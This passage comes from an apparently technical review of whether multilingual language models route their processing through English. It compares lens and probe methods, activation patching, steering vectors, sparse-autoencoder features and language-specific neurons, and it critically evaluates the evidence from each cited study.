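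Their Estonian results don't fit this explanation well. Only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet on the repetition prompts Estonian behaved most like Chinese, with the Estonian word overtaking the English one in the middle layers. The model also took the full detour through English for the single-token Chinese words on the translation and cloze prompts. Tokenization may contribute, but a proper test would compare words in the same language with different numbers of tokens.

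### Nouns and verbs in open-ended text

Most text that people want from a model can continue with more than one correct word, so Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, let models write freely. They had Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B, Mixtral-8x22B and Aya-23-35B each produce 720 sentences from prompts in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For every word a model wrote, they collected the English words that the logit lens decoded across the layers. GPT-4o then graded the best match from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (exact translation), and a word counted as routed through English if it scored at least 4. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand.

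The models often represented nouns and verbs in English first, but Llama-3.1 and Aya-23 rarely did this for prepositions, articles and conjunctions. When Llama-3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but it showed no English counterparts for "du" and "le". In a Dutch sentence, the lens showed "growing" several tokens before a model wrote "kweken" ("to grow"), so the model may have been planning ahead with an English word.

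This difference fits the idea of a space organised by meaning, because the choice between "le" and "la" depends on French grammar and has no equivalent in English. The scoring could also explain part of the difference, since the French "du" combines "of" and "the" and no single English word translates it exactly. But scoring can't be the full explanation, because the Dutch "en" corresponds exactly to "and" and still did not pass through the English word.

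Routing through English also varied between models. For Mandarin, the share of words routed through English was 71% in Gemma-2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama-3.1 and 41% in Aya-23. Schut and colleagues list Gemma-2 as trained on English alone and Aya-23 as trained on 23 languages, so more multilingual training seems to go with less routing. This pattern doesn't explain why Mixtral and Llama-3.1 differ on French and German, which are well represented in both models' training data. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may rely more on English because they have less room for separate representations, but Aya-23 has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1 and relied on English less.

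The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often a suitable English word would turn up by chance. In a model with 80 layers, the lens has 80 chances to decode one, and the grading was fairly generous. One worked example given to GPT-4o accepts "how" as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop" ("on which"). Schut and colleagues separately marked words that can't be classified because they are spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch and English. Comparisons between kinds of word, or between models, are therefore safer than any single figure.

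### Steering with English vectors

Schut and colleagues also intervened on the models. For each of 72 words, such as "animal", they built a separate steering vector in each of five languages, using sentences that contain the word. They then added one of these vectors while the model continued an open-ended prompt, along with a second vector that pushed the output towards the desired language. They counted an attempt as successful if the generated sentence contained the target word and the model did not start repeating itself.

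English topic vectors worked best overall, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from all languages would work equally well. They conclude from the advantage of English that the models choose these words in an English-centred space.

Another possible explanation is that steering vectors, which are estimated from a handful of sentences, are more precise in the language the model knows best. In Llama-3.1, for example, the target words average 1.39 tokens in English, 1.80 in Mandarin, 2.03 in French and 2.12 in German, and a concept spread over several tokens is harder to capture in one vector. English vectors could then work better even if every language used the same concept directions. Testing this would require making the vectors equally precise, for instance by using more sentences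 for the weaker languages. Schut and colleagues also report that topic vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which suggests that the languages share much of the direction.

In another experiment, they mixed the hidden states for a question about a country's capital in two languages, such as "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch equivalent. If each state is the sum of a part for the fact and a part for the language, a mixture contains the full fact and some of each language:

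$$\alpha\,(h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{Dutch}}) + (1-\alpha)\,(h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{English}}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{English}}$$

For most models, accuracy on the mixtures was between the accuracies for the two languages, so they could still recall the fact after mixing. Mixing did change the language of the answer, and all four models tended to answer in English.

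Schut and colleagues present their results as evidence against the concept-space account. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Wendler and colleagues also say that the space favours English, and the result of the mixing experiment is what one would expect if languages share facts. Schut and colleagues suggest that a model might encode a concept in a shared form but use a more English form when it writes. They add that a model may process prompts with one correct answer differently from free writing.

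### The tuned lens

Apart from the interventions, the evidence for an English stage comes from the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, that this method can mislead. The lens leaves out what the later layers add, so if those layers add much the same vector for every input, the lens is wrong by a similar amount each time.

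Belrose and colleagues measured this error by averaging the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and comparing them with the model's averaged final probabilities. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by about 4 to 5 bits (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest models they tested in another family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits. The lens consistently gave too much probability to some tokens and too little to others. This measurement wasn't about languages, but it shows that a fixed bias towards certain tokens, like the one in the "flower" example, is a realistic possibility.

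In some models the lens fails altogether. In more than half of BLOOM's layers, the lens's top token was often the one the model had just read. Wu and colleagues found no clear latent language in BLOOM and attributed this to its balanced training data. They may be right, but the same result could occur because the lens works badly on BLOOM.

The mapping that the tuned lens learns for layer $\ell$ consists of a matrix and a vector:

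$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ approximates what the later layers add on average. The matrix $A_\ell$ accounts for directions whose meaning changes between layer $\ell$ and the end of the model. Training changes only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, not the language model. The resulting readings were less biased than those of the logit lens and predicted the output better.

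Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions that most affected the lens's output at one layer of a small model, erased each in turn from the hidden states, and measured how much the model's own output changed. The directions that affected the lens most also tended to affect the model most, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

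Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens because training it towards the final prediction could erase an English stage from its readings, and none of this removes that worry. In the "flower" example, the hidden state probably also contains a signal that the answer should be in Chinese, since classifiers can identify the language from middle layers almost perfectly. The matrix can convert that signal into higher scores for Chinese tokens, which training rewards. The causal check doesn't rule this out, because the model does use the signal in later layers. A Chinese reading from the tuned lens is therefore weak evidence against an English stage, but an English reading would be much stronger evidence for one because the training works against it.

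### A probe that ignores the output vocabulary

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared both lenses with a probe that doesn't use output tokens at all. They ran up to 100 sentences in each candidate language through a model and recorded the hidden states at each layer. For each language they then fitted a Gaussian distribution, which describes where that language's hidden states are centred and how far they spread. Together these distributions form a Gaussian mixture. For a new hidden state $h$, the probability of language $\ell$ is

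$$q(\ell) = \frac{N(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_k N(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}$$

where $N$ is the Gaussian density, $\mu_\ell$ is the centre for language $\ell$ and $\Sigma_\ell$ its spread.

For example, suppose that in one dimension French hidden states are centred at 0 and English ones at 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The probe assigns a hidden state at 1 a 98% probability of being French. If the languages converge in a later layer, so that the centres are at 0 and 1, a hidden state at 0.25 has only a 56% probability of being French, so convergence appears in the probe's output as uncertainty about the language.

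The mixture probe and the logit lens define "English" differently. A hidden state counts as English under the logit lens if it is close to English *output tokens*, and under the mixture probe if it resembles the hidden states of English *input text*. A French prompt could produce a state that lies among other French states but is closer to "flower" than to "fleur". That state would correctly count as French under the mixture probe and English under the logit lens. Wu and colleagues define anchoring in terms of output tokens, so the mixture probe can't refute it directly.

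The mixture probe has its own bias towards the input language. It is trained on the hidden states of ordinary text in each language, so it tends to detect the input language wherever some trace of it survives. It also has no category for a hidden state that belongs to no language. If a model's middle layers were language-neutral, the probe would still divide the probability among the candidate languages and assign the most to whichever was closest.

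The way the probe compresses hidden states can also distort its results. Before fitting the Gaussians, Bayazit and colleagues keep only enough directions to preserve 98% of the variance. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) examined a related measure with the same threshold in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. The measure counts how many tokens fit another language's distribution better than their own language's, so a high value should mean that the languages mix. BLOOM-7.1B scored 79%. XGLM-4.5B, trained on 30 languages, scored 3%, the same as the mostly English OPT-6.7B. However, a measure based on nearest neighbours showed about as much sharing in XGLM as in BLOOM.

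Holmström and colleagues trace such failures to how the variance is distributed. At BLOOM's highest-scoring layer, two directions carried 98% of the variance, and the compression discarded all the others. In XGLM, it kept 1,702 directions. They found that in models like BLOOM, the information about language lies largely in the discarded directions, so the languages can look mixed because the measure has removed what distinguishes them. The study did not cover the models that Bayazit and colleagues tested, so how much the problem affects those models is unknown.

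### Different answers from the same hidden states

Bayazit and colleagues first applied the logit lens to translation, repetition and cloze prompts like those in the Llama-2 study. On translations between non-English languages, Llama-2-7B again gave English words a high probability. The probability was lower in Aya-23-8B and lower still in Apertus-8B, a recent model with much better multilingual performance, where the target language also became dominant earlier. On INCLUDE, a multilingual test, Apertus scored 53.1%, Aya-23 40.1% and OLMo-2-7B 33.8%. Llama-2 scored 27.7%, only slightly above the much older GPT-2 at 26.2%.

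They then tested open-ended text by applying all three probes to the same hidden states, taken from halfway through INCLUDE questions in ten languages other than English. Because there was no single correct next word, they used each lens to generate short continuations from the middle layers, then used a separate program to identify the language of each continuation.

The apparent latent language depended on the probe. The logit lens gave English a large share of the probability. The tuned lens gave most of it to the language of the question, as expected from its training. The mixture probe also favoured the language of the question and gave English much less weight than the logit lens did. The logit lens and the mixture probe differed most in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Between half and three quarters of the way through the layers of these models, the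 logit lens still showed a strong English signal, while the mixture probe already favoured the language of the question.

The readings also changed from layer to layer in ways that differed between models:

| Model | Logit lens | Mixture probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | strong English signal | early mixing of languages; some states closest to English, others to a third language |
| Aya-23-8B | weaker English signal | early mixing; temporary rise in states closest to English |
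| OLMo-2-7B | bias towards English | languages stay clearly separate through nearly all layers |
| Apertus-8B | little English in late layers | mixed until late; states that leave the input language almost always go to one other than English |

The disagreement is clearest for OLMo-2, whose training is centred on English. The logit lens finds English, but the mixture probe finds a separate region for each language. Both results could be correct if the model separates languages but places each one closer to English output words than to that language's own words. The mixture probe's result could also depend on how many directions the compression kept, as it did for XGLM.

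The topic of the questions made little difference to the readings. Further training to follow instructions had little effect either, although Bayazit and colleagues had expected it to strengthen English because instruction data is often less multilingual. The two kinds of probe also rarely agreed on the dominant language at earlier checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Apertus.

### How much weight each probe deserves

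Bayazit and colleagues say that their comparison can't determine which probe, if any, reflects the model's internal computation, because nobody knows the true latent language. But the probes err in different directions, so some results are more informative than others. An English reading from the logit lens alone could come from a fixed bias towards English. The mixture probe weights each language equally and so shouldn't favour English, which makes its English readings in Llama-2 and Aya-23 stronger evidence, even allowing for the compression. In Apertus, neither probe found a strong pull towards English. The evidence for an English stage is therefore strongest for Llama-2, an old model with weak multilingual ability, and doesn't extend to every newer model.

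The readings from the tuned lens and the mixture probe don't rule out an English stage. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final answer, and the mixture probe is trained to identify the input language. In INCLUDE, the question and answer are usually in the same language, so both probes would favour that language even if the model passed through English on the way. Translation prompts between two non-English languages avoid this problem because they separate the input language, the output language and English. On these prompts, the logit lens detects English in Llama-2.

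The comparison covers only models with seven to nine billion parameters, while the layer-by-layer account of Llama-2 is based on a model with 70 billion. Bayazit and colleagues also did not test interventions such as activation patching, which could show whether a model needs the English-leaning part of a hidden state to produce its answer.

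## Can a concept be changed without changing the language it is expressed in?

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching because probes can't show how a model uses the information they find. They gave Llama-2-7B word-translation prompts and swapped the concept, the output language or both. For simple nouns, they could change either the concept or the language without changing the other.

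### Swapping BOOK for LEMON

Dumas and colleagues write concepts in capitals to distinguish them from words, so BOOK is the concept that "book", "libro" and 书 all express. In their main example, the model has to translate BOOK from German to Italian in the source prompt, and LEMON from French to Chinese in the target prompt. Each prompt contains five example translations, then the word to translate ("Buch" or "citron"), and ends with the answer's opening quotation mark. The correct answers are "libro" and 柠檬.

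They copied the hidden state at the final quotation mark of the source prompt into the same place in the target prompt, one layer at a time. They then measured the probability of each concept in each output language, counting several possible translations, such as "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" for SHOP in French. Over 200 pairs of prompts, the most probable answer depended on the layer of the patch:

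| Layer of the patch | Answer in the example | Concept comes from | Language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon, Chinese) | target prompt | target prompt |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, Italian) | target prompt | source prompt |
| about 16–31 | "libro" (book, Italian) | source prompt | source prompt |

Up to layer 11, the patch makes no difference because the final position doesn't yet hold anything about this particular translation. Dumas and colleagues checked this by patching from source prompts in the same format that paired random words in random languages, so the model had no task to infer. These patches did no harm up to layer 11 either.

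Starting at layer 12, the copied state makes the model answer in Italian. It doesn't yet contain BOOK, so the later layers still get the concept from "citron" earlier in the target prompt, and the model answers "limone". Starting at about layer 16, the copied state also contains BOOK, and the answer becomes "libro".

The patches at layers 12 to 16 therefore change the language but keep the concept. No patch changed only the concept, which would have produced 书. A patch at the final position can't do this, because the output language reaches that position at an earlier layer than the concept does.

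Dumas and colleagues therefore patched the word being translated instead. They replaced the hidden state at the last token of "citron" with the one from "Buch", at a chosen layer and all later ones. The final position still carried the information that the answer should be in Chinese, but the token it got the concept from now represented BOOK. The model gave 书 a very high probability when the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15. Starting after layer 15 is too late because the final position no longer reads from the word.

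### Independent or entangled?

These swaps are compatible with two accounts of what the model stores. On the *independent* account, the hidden state for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is a sum of two parts:

$$z_{C^\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$$

The model represents the concept and the output language in orthogonal subspaces, so either can change without the other. It determines the output language, then the concept, and then the word for that concept in that language.

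On the *entangled* account, the model has no shared concept BOOK, only German BOOK, Dutch BOOK and so on. It also has to work out the input language and then apply a translation step for that pair of languages. With ten languages, this would take 90 translation steps, one for each ordered pair, while the independent account needs only ten ways of putting a concept into words. But the entangled account also predicts 书 in the experiment above, provided that the model can translate German BOOK into Chinese.

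To separate the accounts, Dumas and colleagues took the hidden states for BOOK from five prompts with different language pairs and patched in their average. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. If the independent account is right, the average is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

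If the model represents concept and language separately, averaging the five representations leaves the concept at full strength and blends only the language part, so the model should still be able to translate it. If the two are entangled, the average mixes five different representations of the concept. No single translation step fits that mixture, so the probability of 书 ("book") should fall.

Instead, it rose above its level with a single language pair. Dumas and colleagues compare the average to a majority vote: each language's version of the concept is slightly imperfect, and the errors partly cancel out. Ambiguity could be one source of these errors. For example, the German "Schloss" means both "castle" and "lock", and averaging it with words from languages that distinguish the two would favour the intended meaning.

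Averaging could also have helped by smoothing out the influence of the example words in each prompt. To check this, Dumas and colleagues averaged BOOK over five German–Italian prompts with different examples. This did not raise the probability of 书, so the gain came from using several languages.

### Entangled accounts that survive the test

The averaging argument assumes that different versions of a concept would interfere with each other, but some entangled models would pass the test. Suppose a model has a separate direction for BOOK in each of five languages, and each language's hidden state has strength 1 along its own direction. The average of the five states then has strength 0.2 along each direction. If each direction contributes to producing 书 in proportion to the state's strength along it, the contributions add up to 5 × 0.2 = 1, the same as from a single language's state. If some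 versions were faulty, the average could even work better than a single version.

The result would be different if a route needed a strength of at least 0.5 to work, because the average would then activate none of them. The experiment therefore counts against entangled models that have such thresholds or must select one input language before they translate, but not against models whose routes simply add together. Completely separate directions are unlikely, because translations have more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences do. But a concept could have a large common part and a smaller part that depends on the language. Dumas and colleagues allow for this, saying that finer probing would be needed to find subtler entanglement.

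A more specific weakness is that Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer. One fifth of the average came from a prompt containing the Chinese word for the concept, which the model might have been able to copy. Dumas and colleagues replicated the experiment in other languages, and their next experiment avoids the problem in English and French.

### Writing definitions of an averaged concept

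In that experiment, the model had to define a word. The prompt listed other words with their definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and ended with the word to define. Dumas and colleagues replaced that word's hidden state with the average hidden state for a different concept, taken from prompts in several languages, and let the model write the definition. They averaged over Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean words when the definitions were in English, and over Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish words when they were in French.

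A separate language model scored each definition by its similarity to reference definitions of the intended concept. Definitions from averaged hidden states scored as well as or slightly better than those the model being studied wrote when it saw the word itself. Scores were similar whether the hidden states came from translation prompts or definition prompts. Since the model can both translate and describe these representations, they probably encode more than matches between pairs of words.

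Averaging also improved translation in Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-7B and Aya-23-8B, all released before 2025. But in Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen, patches at the final position less often produced the target concept in the source language. These models seem to determine the language and the concept in layers that overlap more than they do in Llama-2-7B. The evidence on model size is mixed. Wu and colleagues suggest that sharing may increase with a model's capacity, because BLOOM did little better than chance on one of their stricter tests. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025), however, reports that larger models' hidden states are more likely to depart from the shared representation, even though these models retrieve knowledge across languages better.

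The concepts were also easy. They came from a list of 200 drawable things, such as an apple or an ant, and most languages have a word for each. Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts tied to one language. Their example is the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature. Abstract nouns would also be a harder test, because their meanings match less closely between languages.

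### Facts in several languages

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) used patching to study prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". Here Paris is the subject, "capital of" is the relation, and the model has to supply the object, France. They tested English and ten other languages in XGLM and EuroLLM, which have the same basic design as the Llama models, and in mT5, which reads the input with one stack of layers and writes the output with another. All three were trained on a more even mix of languages than Llama-2.

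Fierro and colleagues copied the hidden state at the last position of an English prompt into a prompt in another language. The model could then apply the relation from the English prompt to the subject of the other prompt. They conclude that the last position holds a kind of instruction, which specifies what to look up and in which language to answer. On their account, the representations of subjects and relations are largely independent of language, but the retrieval of the answer is not. This fits their finding that, in XGLM and EuroLLM, feed-forward networks did much of the retrieval in most languages, whereas attention did most of it in English.

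In both translation and factual prompts, the model represents the instruction before it resolves the content. In a translation prompt, the instruction is "say it in Chinese" and the content is a concept like BOOK. Dumas and colleagues found that the language comes before the concept. In a factual prompt, XGLM and EuroLLM represent the relation first and the output language later. Both papers describe this order as the opposite of the one Dumas and colleagues found. The results conflict less than this suggests, because the relation is part of the instruction. The closer counterpart to BOOK is France, which the model resolves only after both the relation and the language are in place. Factual prompts do add a stage at which the model has represented what to look up but not yet the language of the answer.

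These results cover only facts that the models recalled correctly. EuroLLM got 2,332 facts right in English but only 42 in Japanese, and Fierro and colleagues excluded languages with too few correct answers. The results therefore leave out the languages a model handles worst, where representations might well not be shared.

### Grammatical features

Grammar is a harder case for sharing than names of objects, because languages differ in which distinctions they mark and how. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for common representations of properties such as number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

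$$h = b + \sum_i f_i v_i + \varepsilon$$

Each direction $v_i$ is a *feature*, $f_i$ is its strength in this hidden state, $b$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. Most strengths are zero for any one hidden state. A feature often has a clearer meaning than a single neuron, which may respond to several unrelated things.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each grammatical property in each of 23 languages to recognise the property from middle-layer hidden states. They then estimated which 32 features influenced each classifier most. The lists for the same property in different languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. At 50%, two languages share about 21 of their 32 features. Lists for different properties overlapped by 13.9% on average, so the shared features are not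 merely ones that matter for every grammatical property.

One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. English barely marks grammatical gender, so this feature is hard to explain as a translation into English words. Schut and colleagues found that articles and prepositions rarely pass through English, and this feature adds evidence that languages can share a representation of grammar even if the logit lens shows no English word for it. Brinkmann and colleagues still expect the shared features to be biased towards English.

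To test whether the shared features mattered, Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that was on the lists of at least two languages. The classifiers' performance for Llama-3 fell to 61%, near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it almost as much, to 64%. This shows that the classifiers depend on the shared features, but not whether the model uses them. The researchers therefore also changed the strengths of features while the model was translating, and report that this altered the grammar of the output with few side effects. This is better evidence that the model uses these features, although they tested only tense, gender and number in English, French, German and Turkish.

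### Steering Spanish and Chinese with English words

Wu and colleagues tested whether an English steering vector could change the mood of text in another language. They had Llama-3 continue the beginnings of 1,000 Spanish texts and 1,000 Chinese product reviews. They built the vector from "Good" and "Bad" at layer 17 and added it at the start of the text with a strength of 5, reversing its sign to make the text more negative. For comparison, they also built vectors from "Bueno" and "Malo" in Spanish and from 好 and 坏 in Chinese.

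A separate classifier scored the sentiment of the continuations, with higher scores for more positive text. Wu and colleagues report these means and standard deviations over ten runs:

| Steering words | Spanish text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.143 ± 0.022 | 0.178 ± 0.030 |
| negative, in the language of the text | 0.125 ± 0.034 | 0.152 ± 0.040 |
| negative, in English | 0.139 ± 0.026 | 0.161 ± 0.029 |
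| positive, in the language of the text | 0.175 ± 0.035 | 0.153 ± 0.034 |
| positive, in English | 0.159 ± 0.026 | 0.179 ± 0.032 |

The paper describes steering across languages as consistently successful, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Every sentiment shift produced by English words is smaller than one standard deviation. If the ten runs are independent, the largest shifts, 0.017 for Chinese and 0.016 for Spanish, are no more than about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference. The positive Chinese words even made the Chinese text more negative. With the English vectors, sentiment does rise in the expected order in both languages, from negatively steered to unsteered to positively steered text, which would happen by chance about once in 36 times. The continuations also stayed about as fluent and relevant as they were without steering, but one would expect that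 if the vectors had very little effect.

A much clearer result came from Llama-2, where the negative English vector lowered the sentiment of Spanish text from 0.144 to 0.097, about five standard errors, while the negative Spanish vector left it at 0.143. So English words can steer Spanish text, at least in this model and toward negative sentiment, and here they worked better than Spanish words.

### Why the vectors came from hidden states

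Wu and colleagues could have used a simpler vector, the difference between the unembeddings of "Good" and "Bad". They did use unembedding differences for code, images and sound. For languages, this method has a flaw that a little algebra brings out. Suppose the vocabulary's output vectors have a parallel layout across languages, so that

$$u_{\text{Bueno}} - u_{\text{Malo}} \approx u_{\text{Good}} - u_{\text{Bad}} = d$$

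If $c\,d$ is added to a hidden state and survives to the last layer, the score of "Bueno" rises relative to that of "Malo" by

$$c\,(u_{\text{Bueno}} - u_{\text{Malo}}) \cdot d \approx c\,\lVert d \rVert^2$$

The Spanish text would become more positive just because of how the output vectors are arranged, even if the middle layers processed Spanish and English in entirely different ways. Differences between middle-layer hidden states are a better test, since the hypothesis predicts that these states are similar across languages. But they only partly solve the problem, because a hidden-state difference can contain part of $d$, which later layers may pass along almost unchanged, as in the experiments by Zahedi and colleagues.

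### What a successful intervention proves

A successful patch or steering vector shows that later layers *can* use a representation from one language while producing text in another. It doesn't show that they normally do so, because the intervention may create a hidden state that never occurs when the model processes ordinary text. An average over five languages and a steering vector at five times its original size are both artificial in this sense. The patch from "Buch" to "citron" is closer to normal operation, since the copied states come from an ordinary translation prompt.

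A success is also weaker evidence if it could easily happen by accident. A random disturbance is very unlikely to make a model produce the exact Chinese word for "book" when neither prompt asks for that word. Sentiment, however, varies along a single scale, and many disturbances could push it in either direction. Wu and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same size, which makes the small shifts they found even harder to interpret.

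Neither experiment shows that the shared space is anchored in English. Steering with English shows that English representations work in Spanish text, but if the space is shared, Russian ones should work too. Showing that English has a special position requires comparing several steering languages, as Schut and colleagues did, and making sure that the vectors are equally precise. The prompts in the BOOK and LEMON example contain no English, and their success is compatible with both a neutral concept space and one that leans towards English.

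These experiments also don't test whether a model needs the shared representation. Testing that would require removing the part of the hidden state that languages share and checking whether ordinary translation fails.

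## Do models translate into English, reason, and translate back?

In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a three-stage account of how models answer questions that aren't in English. In this account, the early layers convert the question into English, the middle layers solve the task in English, and the last layers put the answer into the language of the question. It also holds that, within the middle stage, attention does the reasoning and the feed-forward networks supply facts from several languages. To test the account, they disabled parts of a model and checked which abilities it lost.

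The account began when Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to decode hidden states for non-English questions. They found mostly non-English tokens in the early layers, mostly English ones in the middle, and mostly non-English ones again at the end.

The semantic hub hypothesis makes a weaker claim about the middle stage than the three-stage account, in which the model works in English. Under the hypothesis, languages share a space at that stage, and English output tokens lie closest to that space. The difference matters for anything English doesn't express, such as the grammatical gender of a French noun. A shared space could represent gender like any other property, but a translation into English would lose it unless the model also stored it somewhere else.

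### Three ways to find language-specific neurons

To disable a language, researchers first have to find the neurons that serve it. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran Wikipedia text in seven languages through Llama-2 and recorded how often each neuron was active, meaning that its value was above zero. If $p_k$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ that activate a neuron, its language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is

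$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k, \qquad p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m}$$

With four languages and base-2 logarithms, a neuron that is equally active in all four scores 2 bits. One that is equally active in two and inactive in the others scores 1 bit, and one that is active in only one scores 0. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. Because a neuron that fires only on one French token in a million would also score 0, they required a high activation rate in at least one language. The threshold was 51.5% in the largest Llama-2.

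Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treated each neuron as a detector for a language. For each neuron, they ranked 3,000 texts in six languages by how strongly each text activated it, then measured how consistently texts in a given language, such as French, ranked highest. For each language, they kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, which are consistently less active on texts in that language.

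Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured what happens to a layer's output when a neuron is removed:

$$\text{Imp}(N \mid c) = \lVert T_{\setminus N}(h) - T(h) \rVert$$

Here $T(h)$ is the hidden state after the layer when the model reads document $c$, and $T_{\setminus N}(h)$ is the same state with neuron $N$ set to zero. A "neuron" in this definition is any row or column of a parameter matrix, including those in attention. A neuron counts as specific to Chinese if its importance exceeds a threshold for every document in a Chinese collection.

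This last method doesn't compare languages, so a neuron that is vital for all of them would count as specific to each. That may explain why Tang and colleagues found far fewer neurons specific to English than to any other language, while Zhao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that English has especially many.

The entropy method has weaknesses too. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), it counts a neuron shared by several languages as specific to each of them if the entropy is low enough. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that the results depend heavily on the thresholds. The total number of language-specific neurons therefore reflects the chosen threshold rather than a property of the model. Tang and colleagues report about 23,000 of them among the 2.29 million neurons in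 the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 because they set out to select 1%.

### Where the neurons lie and what they do

The distribution of these neurons across layers is more informative, because the method doesn't fix it in advance. In the same model, the second layer has about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four layers have more than 1,000 each. Kojima and colleagues also found most of the neurons they identified in the first and last few layers of Llama-2, XGLM and BLOOM. In the smallest XGLM, the overlap between any two languages was less than 5%.

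Tang and colleagues then switched off one language's neurons at a time and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10:

| Language of the question | Neurons found | Nothing off | Random neurons off | Own neurons off | Most harmful other language off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5,153 | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 6,082 | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
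| Spanish | 6,154 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 4,980 | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 6,106 | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 5,216 | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

The model does worst in each language without that language's own neurons, but it does almost as badly in French without the Spanish ones. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons are the same, probably because the two languages share characters. Without its Chinese neurons, the model answered a question in Simplified Chinese with a jumble of Traditional characters and English. Some of these neurons may therefore respond more to a writing system than to a language, which would fit the claim in the title of *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026).

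Only 836 neurons were specific to English. Tang and colleagues suggest that the dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. Alternatively, the neurons used for English may also be active for other languages, which would make their entropy too high for the method to select them. A shared space anchored in English would produce this result.

Activating the neurons can change the output language, apparently while leaving most of the content intact. Kojima and colleagues fixed a language's neurons at their usual values for that language and let models write from an empty prompt. The share of German texts rose from 0% to 95% in the smallest XGLM, but only to 23% in Llama-2-7B. When they asked Llama-2-7B to translate an English sentence without naming a target language, it repeated the English. With the German neurons fixed, it wrote a German translation. Tang and colleagues used a similar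 intervention to make Llama-2-70B answer Indonesian questions in Indonesian 99% of the time, up from 40%, and the answers were slightly better.

### Switching off one stage at a time

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used their removal method on two models with seven billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral. Switching off about 0.13% of the neurons in Mistral lowered its average score for summaries in four languages from 25.8 to 0.21, while switching off equally many random neurons made no real difference. They then switched off the neurons in one stage at a time. The table shows how many points Mistral gained or lost:

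| Neurons switched off | Task | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| first 6 layers | reading comprehension | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| middle layers | reading comprehension | −3.9 | −8.7 |
| middle layers | mathematics | −7.8 | −7.9 |
| middle layers, attention only | general knowledge | −10.1 | −8.6 |
| middle layers, feed-forward only | general knowledge | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| last 3 layers | summaries | +0.3 | −1.5 |

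The first row supports the idea that other languages need an early stage that English mostly doesn't. However, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues chose where the first stage ends by looking for the division that harmed Chinese most and English least on this same task. The German and Spanish results are more convincing because those languages weren't used to make that choice and still lost 6.2 and 6.6 points.

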